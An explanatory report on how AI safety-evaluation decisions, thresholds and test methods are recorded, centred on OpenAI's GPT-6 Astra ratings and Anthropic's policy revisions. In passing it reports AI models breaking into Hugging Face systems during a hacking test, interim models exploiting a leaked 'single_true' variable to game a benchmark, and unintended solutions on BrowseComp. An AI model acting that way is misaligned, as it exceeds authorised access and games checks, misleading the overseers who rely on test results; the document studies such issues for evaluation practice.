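# Recording how safety evaluation decisions for AI models were made and why

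## What is decided in a safety evaluation, and what a record of it must contain

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model consists of one or more tests of what the model can do, or tends to do, that could lead to people being harmed. Most of the models tested are large language models, which are general-purpose systems that write text and code and can operate a computer. The companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test each major model before they release it, and sometimes before their own staff may use it.

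Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's protections. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that all such measurements are proxies. Testers cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a chatbot would help with one, so they measure something related, such as its answers to questions about laboratory protocols. People have to choose the proxy and judge what a score on it means for the real danger.

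An evaluation decision is a choice about how to test a model, how to interpret the results, or what to do in response. A decision record is a written account of that choice, the evidence and reasons for it, the alternatives rejected, and the names or roles of those who made it.

### One model from test to release

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it gave its highest rating for cyberattack ability. The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks. The framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" level, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". The main public sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026), a post from two days earlier.

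The first decision is which harms to test for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises test builders to settle first which decision the test will serve, then how harm could come about, then which ability an attacker would most need. OpenAI tested Astra for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattack ability and for the ability to speed up AI research. It put biology ahead of chemistry because biological threats could be more severe. Other harms get little or no testing before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, argues that monitoring after release deals better with influence operations than advance testing does. It adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Decisions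 not to test for a harm are evaluation decisions too, and they are easy to overlook because they produce no score.

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause harm through cyberattacks. A criminal might use it against well-defended systems, or it might do damage on its own by taking an action nobody had authorised. The second possibility had a precedent from earlier in 2026, when other OpenAI models working on a hacking test named ExploitGym broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

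The next decision is which tests to use. OpenAI had used three tests to check for the Critical level in biology. It kept one, retired two and added three. In one of the retired tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". The other retired test used software predictions rather than laboratory measurements to judge whether a DNA design worked, so a better score might have meant only that the model had learned to copy the software's mistakes.

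OpenAI also changed the cyber tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. The company therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended.

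Testers must also decide how much effort to put into getting a model to show its full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it can change the result. In one trial, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser. They ran Astra at a very high effort setting, with up to 64 subordinate agents, and did not allow themselves to give it any ideas. Astra broke in after 29 hours. If the experts had stopped after one day, they would have recorded a failure. They then found that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

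Refusals raise the same problem, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On a test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory work, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. Only the second score was above OpenAI's warning line of 80% for that test.

Setting a threshold for a test score is itself a decision. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" and based some on the measured performance of human experts and others partly on a survey of 14 outside specialists. Someone must then decide how to combine several scores into one rating. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, but OpenAI thought two of those three might now be too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the fourth, Astra scored 45.37%, refusals included, against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI rated the model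 High as a precaution.

The cybersecurity evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts reported complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two alternative definitions of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. It published Irregular's finding alongside its own but did not explain how it had weighed the two.

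The rating then determined how strong the safeguards had to be. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, put filters around it, and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. Internally, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to harden its training systems. It left one older programming interface without the new monitor because, it said, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Anthropic openly made a similar trade-off in June 2026, when it sought a fast and safe release "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It released one model in two forms: Claude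 Fable 5 for the public, with filters on cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, with some filters lifted.

The last decision is whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all this. There is no formula for this decision. OpenAI's governance framework describes the finding that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment". For residual risk, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against the strength of the safeguards, with a margin for safety. On 1 September it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, but warned that the new monitor could miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

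Other developers follow much the same steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a general pattern in which a model crosses a threshold and the developer applies protections, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

### Who decides, and who else tests

The people who run the tests seldom make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews written reports, assesses the residual risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. For Astra, the group had an internal Safeguards Report with details that OpenAI withheld from the public summary, partly because they might help attackers. At Anthropic,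 one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination about risk after subject experts write up their findings and colleagues comment, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

These arrangements change quickly. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a new version of the framework that summer. Anyone who reads about a decision a year later needs to know which version of the rules applied and who held which role at the time.

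Outside organisations also test models. Besides Irregular, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, examined Astra before its release, and the research organisation METR tested Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own field. Outside findings inform the developer's decision but do not replace it. UK AISI considers the science too new for an outside test to certify that a system is safe. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described the whole arrangement as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation.

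### Logs, reports and reasons

Developers write several kinds of document about their safety evaluations, though they may not publish all of them. A system card is a developer's public report on one model and its tests, which some companies call a model card or model report. Anthropic issues one with each major release and uses it to explain how the new model changes the company's latest risk assessment.

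In a periodic risk report, a developer makes its case for how much risk all its current models pose with protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also calls for the report to include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers provide something close to this, a "strong argument" that, for example, using a model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

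Any of these documents may contain reasons for particular decisions, but a reader cannot rely on finding them. It helps to distinguish a log of what testers ran, a report of the results, and a record of why somebody made a choice. For the 60-question laboratory test, the log would hold every question, Astra's answers, the settings, and which answers were marked as refusals. The report consists of the figures 63.33% and 90.00% and the warning line of 80%.

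The record would cover the choice to count refusals as correct answers. OpenAI said it did this to avoid underestimating the model, but it had other options. SecureBio left refused questions out of the score in its own tests of Astra, and that method would give about 86% on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI could also have used a version of the model without the training to refuse, as it did for several of the Critical-level tests. A reader with the log could recalculate the score under any of these rules, but would still not know whether OpenAI had considered the other options or why it had rejected them.

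### The fields of a decision record

A decision record needs at least nine fields. The table applies them to Astra's High rating in biology, using what OpenAI published.

| Field | What belongs in it | Astra's High rating in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The choice, in one sentence | Should OpenAI treat Astra as able to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat? |
| Options | Every serious alternative, including those rejected | Treat as High, or as below High |
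| Evidence | The results and other facts used, with a pointer to the logs | Three of four laboratory-knowledge tests above the warning line; red-teaming, outside tests and earlier uplift studies |
| Reasons | Why this evidence favours this option | Practical laboratory skill is probably a main obstacle for novices; caution |
| Uncertainty | What could make the judgement wrong | Two tests may be too easy by now; scores show only a lower bound on ability |
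| Dissent | Who disagreed, and on what grounds | None published |
| Decision-maker | The person or body with authority | "We"; no named person or group |
| Date | When the decision took effect, and under which version of the rules | Card dated 3 September 2026; no separate date for the rating |
| What would reopen it | New facts that should prompt a fresh look | Results from further laboratory uplift studies |

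OpenAI's published account fills most of the rows. The gaps are in the rows about people, and the internal documents may well fill them. An empty dissent field is ambiguous because it can mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked for objections. "None raised", with a list of those consulted, is a better entry.

The uncertainty field should record specific doubts, not just a general caution. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is a useful example. Anthropic considered whether the model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon. It decided that the model could not, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic also wrote that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, that the model could probably speed up expert teams, and that it might already match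 world-class experts in a few areas. These details show a later reader how close the decision was and which improvements in the next model would overturn it.

The last field already has a counterpart in company policy. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such a condition is most useful when it is an event someone could notice, such as a named study reporting its results or an outside tester getting past a particular safeguard.

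Each record should cover one decision. The choice to retire a biology test and the choice to release Astra drew on different evidence, and probably involved different people on different days. A single entry for both would hide who was responsible for each.

### What the records are for

Records of these decisions support accountability, because after an accident a board, a regulator or a court can use them to find out who accepted which risk and why. They also help test builders learn from each other's mistakes, even small ones. In OpenAI's protein test, a variable name gave away the answer, and a test builder elsewhere who reads about it can check for the same leak.

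The third is consistency between cases, so that similar models get similar treatment unless there is a reason not to. OpenAI is already consistent in some ways. It counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, as it had in earlier system cards, and it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had passed it.

A precedent is an earlier decision that counts as a reason to decide a similar later case in the same way. Repetition alone does not make a precedent, since two teams can reach the same answer independently. The later team has to take the earlier decision as a reason or distinguish it, which means showing that the new case differs in a way that matters. A casebook is a maintained collection of decided cases, published to guide later decisions. To turn a folder of old decision records into a casebook, somebody has to select the cases worth following, keep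 them up to date and publish them.

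## Setting a threshold and recording where it came from

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger protections. Developers usually set one by working backwards from the harm. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for example, Google DeepMind first identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. Testers then have to choose a test as a proxy for those abilities and a score that will trigger action. Each step depends on an assumption that later readers cannot work out from the score alone.

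### From a route to harm to a score

A route to harm describes who would do the damage, with what resources and by what steps. For its High level in biology, OpenAI assumes a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon is based on an attacker with more resources, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

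The route also needs a baseline, because a model adds to the danger only if it helps an attacker more than what they already have. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. The same model looks less helpful against a later baseline, so the record has to give the baseline year.

Next, the developer picks the ability on which the route depends, assuming that a lack of it is what stops attackers now. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took the likely obstacle to be practical laboratory skill. If the real obstacle is getting materials, a model that teaches laboratory skills perfectly will change little. A model could also be dangerous well below the threshold if attackers can get round the obstacle in some other way. The record should state the supposed obstacle, the evidence for it and the other obstacles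 considered.

The test comes next. It is a proxy, and its designers assume that a model that scores high would also be of real help to an attacker. It helps to record what the test leaves out and whether the omission makes the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

The score that triggers action needs a comparison, such as the performance of human experts, and a safety margin for what the test may have missed. Margins are hard to justify. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous. The company dropped the figure a year later because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict a precise buffer. In 2024 it also stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model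 was far enough from the threshold. That lets testers use better tests as they appear, but it leaves no number to check, so the decision depends entirely on the written argument.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Unlike these steps, a risk threshold settles how much harm is tolerable. It is the level of expected harm above which a developer or regulator treats the risk as unacceptable. Older industries have long used such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

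*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers should do the same and gives several arguments in favour. A company that fixes the acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it later estimates. It can also spend its safety budget consistently across dangers, and it avoids committing too early to particular safeguards.

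The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of risk from AI are very unreliable. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce low estimates. And somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate authority to make that choice. Capabilities are easier to test than risks. Their paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then act mainly on the capability thresholds.

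Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 2% a year. If society will tolerate 3%, each group's chance can rise to about 0.15%, so the capability threshold should be set where a model raises an attacker's chance of success by half. If only five groups try, the starting risk is about 0.5%, and a rise of the same one percentage point, to about 1.5%, allows each group's chance to triple. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of groups, which is a guess that no test of a model can check.

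This helps explain why companies mostly act on capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 contained them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

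A capability threshold implies some view of acceptable risk, even if nobody has stated it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Recording even a rough range for these limits, labelled as a guess, would let a critic dispute the view of risk behind the threshold.

### The persuasion rating of GPT-4o

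Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. It rated each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. For persuasion, Medium meant a model could produce content about as convincing as typical human writing, such as a news article. GPT-4o could speak as well as write, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, reports tests of its persuasiveness in both forms.

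For text, OpenAI measured how much articles written by GPT-4o, and conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot, changed participants' opinions on selected political topics. It compared these changes with those produced by articles from professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the professionals' articles overall, but it was in three of twelve instances.

For the voice study, OpenAI instead surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured shifts in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by humans, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later OpenAI surveyed participants again and found effects close to zero.

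OpenAI compared these results with thresholds it had registered in advance. It rated voice as Low and found that text had "marginally crossed into medium risk". The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. Under the framework, the highest category rating set the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated Medium or lower, so this rating did not prevent release.

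Registering the thresholds before seeing the results was good practice, since it stops testers from choosing a threshold that suits the outcome. But the system card does not give the thresholds, so a reader cannot tell why three wins out of twelve, without any overall advantage, counted as Medium, or what two wins would have meant. Chance alone could produce a few wins. The rating is harder to follow because the framework's own definition required only parity with typical human writing, which a model that roughly matched professionals would easily meet. The published account doesn't show whether OpenAI applied a stricter rule or the model fell short of the professionals on most topics.

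Choosing to compare individual messages also meant assuming that the harm would come from unusually convincing ones. But a propagandist might get more use from a model that writes ordinary messages cheaply and in enormous numbers, and neither study would have detected that risk.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* again rated a model Medium for persuasion. By then the company was using other tests, including one in which the model tried to persuade another model to hand over money. Two months later, OpenAI published a second version of the framework, which dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. The company said it would address the problem in other ways, such as investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its tools for political campaigning. That fits its later preference for monitoring influence operations after release.

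Some other companies' policies did cover this kind of harm. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's policy listed harmful manipulation and NVIDIA's listed persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI's reasons for no longer tracking the category concern how best to respond to the harm and do not imply that models had become less persuasive. Someone who finds the category missing from a later OpenAI system card could easily conclude that they had, so a decision to stop tracking a harm needs its own record, including the last rating before the change.

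### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times since 2023. It keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, most with a redline (a copy that marks every changed word), so readers can follow a threshold through its revisions.

The 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic demoted it to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. The company said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities did not require stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025.

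The lower of those levels is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy required such an analysis only after a model reached that level.

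Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the earlier versions included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and it includes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

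The table lists what happened to the thresholds from then on.

| Version and date | Threshold | New wording, in brief | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1, 2 April | Automated AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Readers could take the old wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity |
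| 3.2, 29 April | No change | Only the rules on outside review and briefings changed | Not applicable |
| 3.3, 26 May | New biological and chemical weapons | A model could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts; before, it had to give threat actors significant help | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4, 8 July | Automated AI research | Progress must also be double the fastest extended pace seen before AI contributed much | The old wording might cover a steady or slowing trend |

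Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version in early December 2026.

The threshold's wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was short and easy to misread. Version 3.1 defined doubling as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, AI development scales up ninefold. A doubled year would then require a factor of 81, because the gains multiply. On its website, Anthropic called the April changes minor and said they did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

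The July revision is short but important. Version 3.1 had compared the pace of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Suppose that expected pace had dropped to a fourfold gain a year because researchers were running out of easy improvements, while actual progress was sixteenfold. Version 3.1 would count that as double, because four squared is sixteen. If the best sustained pace before AI contributed much had been ninefold, version 3.4 would require an 81-fold gain. The revision also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could lead" to it.

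Anthropic explained its threshold in some detail. Colleagues had asked whether a constant or slowing rate of progress should count as meeting the threshold if it was still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company decided it should not, because the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a trend that is not speeding up may simply continue. Anthropic conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

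For biological and chemical weapons, the test in version 3.0 was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, the test has been whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The change also lowered the severity of the harm considered, from catastrophes far beyond COVID-19 to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

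### The dispute over moved thresholds

Critics accuse Anthropic of moving its thresholds when its models get close to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. After the May change, he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the revised weapons threshold was "strictly harder" to pass and "another weakening" of the policy. He objected most to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters.

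Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the new wording took effect, and described the change there as a clarification. Mowshowitz rejected that word, as did *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post also doubted that the company was right to skip new evaluations after rewriting the threshold.

The timing partly supports the critics. The February rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic admitted difficulty. The July revision came a week before the cut-off date of the company's next risk report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date.

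The May revision raised the ability a model must have but lowered the severity of the attack, so "strictly harder" is not quite right. A model that could stand in for a leading specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. Such models may well be rarer than those that would have crossed only the old threshold, so the critics could still be right about the overall effect.

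The reply is that the early thresholds were badly specified and needed fixing. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that two years of use had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and it has always called the policy a living document. The reply is convincing for automated research, because "two years of progress in one" has more than one meaning, as readers outside the company pointed out, and the definition didn't cover the case of a slowing trend. Even Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that more specific statements had replaced simple ones.

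Anthropic's disclosure in November also counts in its favour. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the automated research threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. If the July revision was an attempt to avoid ever disclosing this, it failed within four months, though it might still have delayed the disclosure.

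The reply is weaker for the weapons threshold. The changelog gives a single phrase as the reason, and the old wording, though vague, had no obvious contradiction.

The date of a change alone can't show whether people changed a threshold to fix a flaw or to avoid the consequences of crossing it. A vague threshold causes no trouble while every model is far below it. People notice its flaws when they have to apply it to a model that might exceed it, which is also when they have the most to gain from moving it. Readers also need to know what the people who changed the wording knew at the time and what the change let them avoid.

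A record of a changed threshold should contain the old and new wording and note which elements became stricter or looser. It should describe a concrete case that the old wording got wrong, as Anthropic did in July. It should identify who first raised the problem, when, and which test results they had already seen, since a complaint that predates the results is easier to believe. It should also list the duties that crossing the threshold would have triggered under the old wording. At Anthropic, for example, crossing the automated research threshold makes a full outside review compulsory if the public version of a risk report leaves out important information.

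The names of the people who approve a threshold matter as well. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports in which the company applies its thresholds, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board has to approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board's members. A record of what the board asked and what it was told about current models would show whether the board's approval was a real check.

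The most useful entry is a rating of the strongest current models, including unreleased ones, under both the old and new wordings on the day of the change. If the ratings agree, the revision has not yet spared the company any obligations, and if they differ, the company has to defend the difference openly. Anthropic's changelog does not include these paired ratings, though its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the May and July revisions further. A developer would give outsiders most of what they need by continuing to report results against the old wording for one more generation of models.

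## Recording how the tests were built and run

Once a developer sets a threshold, testers have to produce a score to compare with it. The same model can get quite different scores on what looks like the same test, depending on choices the testers make as they build and run it, so the record or its logs must preserve those choices.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 120 questions about laboratory work and has set a threshold of 70%, or 84 correct answers. The model answers 78 correctly (65%), so it appears to be below the threshold.

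Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating a test result like a laboratory experiment and asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, lists many details a reader needs to answer these questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

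Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends ways to design, run and report tests. Its general case for careful records is that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic uses "safety eval" for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and excludes tests of specific capabilities. The record should make clear which kind of test it covers, because refusals are part of what a propensity test measures but can hide what the model knows in a capability test like the invented one.

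### Questions and grading

The record should state the number of questions, their source and format, and how testers decided which answers were right. If testers used only part of a longer test, the record should explain how they picked that part.

The format of the questions alone can change what a score means. Batalis compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. If each of the 120 questions offered four options, a model that knew 64 answers and guessed the other 56 would get about 14 of those right by luck, for a total of about 78. A reader who assumed the model had answered without seeing any options would think it knew about 14 more answers than it did.

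Testers should also note whether the model could have seen the questions in training. Anthropic's original system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of the model's scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, but it had used the public test questions too. In November 2025 it corrected the card and replaced the scores with scores on a semi-private set.

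Grading adds its own errors. In the invented case, wrongly rejecting six answers would be enough to hide that the model had reached the threshold. For human graders, the record should include their qualifications and instructions, how many graded each answer, how often they disagreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a model does the grading, testers should name it, keep its instructions, and compare its grades with human experts' grades on a sample of answers. Anthropic asks for a similar comparison in its guidance on grants for research into users' wellbeing. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one under test, which makes sense because automated graders can favour models from their own family.

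Reading the transcripts can catch other errors. After Anthropic improved its checks on Claude Opus 4.6's answers in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, it found 11 problems that a multi-agent version had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic could correct the score only because it had kept the answers. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

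### Model version and safeguards

A developer may test many versions of a model during training. Testers should record exactly which version they used and whether the developer released that same version. A later version may well be more capable, so if they tested an earlier one, they should estimate the difference in capability, even roughly.

They also need to record which safeguards were active and how they counted refusals. If 10 of the 42 wrong answers in the invented case were refusals, counting them as correct, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, would raise the score to 88 of 120 (73%), which is above the threshold.

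*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's protections), or after stealing the model. Tests with safeguards show how well the safeguards work, but only against the attacks testers have tried. The table shows how the paper interprets each combination of results.

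| | The protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably low risk, even if the safeguards fail | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe behind a restricted interface; the developer must keep the model itself secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

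Readers cannot tell which cell applies when a report covers only one of the two tests. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found this was common. Google had published results from dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that did not specify which version Meta had tested. OpenAI had reported both sets of results for its o1 model.

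Recording how often a supposedly unrestricted model refused requests is better than relying on a label such as "without guardrails" alone. Meta used that phrase for cybersecurity tests in which the model still refused some requests. Removing safeguards can also damage a model's abilities. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so a developer that tested only the unrestricted version would have underestimated the model.

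### Elicitation effort

A low score can mean the model is weak or the testers did not try hard. Readers can judge which only if the record includes the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and the hours staff spent improving the setup.

The record should also describe the harness, which is the software that runs the model through a task and connects it to its tools. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. For claims about a model's full ability, OpenAI advises evaluators to use the strongest credible setup and to report its cost and why they consider it credible.

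Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the machines running a test can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. If two companies leave this configuration out of their reports, a reader may think a difference in scores came from the models when it came from the machines.

### Runs, uncertainty and human baselines

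The 120 questions are a sample of the similar questions testers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If the questions are independent, a score of 65% has a standard error of the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 120, or about 4.4 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.5 points either side, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 74%.

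The threshold of 70% lies inside that interval. If the developer uses the point estimate of 65%, the model is below the threshold. If the developer uses the upper bound, it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Under the second rule, the developer would treat the model as below the threshold only if it got 73 or fewer answers right. The two rules give different results for every score from 74 to 83, so the developer has to record which one applies before anyone sees the result. Using the upper bound is more cautious, but with a short test it will trigger protections for many models that do not need them.

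*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED Canada's post for an international network of government evaluators, proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The simple formula gives too narrow an interval when questions are related. If the invented test has 30 laboratory protocols with four questions on each, and a model tends to get all four right or all four wrong, the test is effectively closer to 30 questions than 120. If the model always got all four right or all four wrong, the correct interval would be twice as wide, from 48% to 82%. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that on popular benchmarks, standard errors corrected for related questions can be more than three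 times the simple ones.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several runs reduces that noise. But repeating the questions doesn't broaden the sample of topics, so ten runs of 120 questions are not equivalent to one run of 1,200 different questions. The record should therefore give the number of runs and the number of questions separately.

It should also explain how testers combined several runs into one score. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most useful. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum may matter more if a single dangerous answer could do great harm. A score of 65% is weaker evidence of ability if it was the best of five runs than if it was their average.

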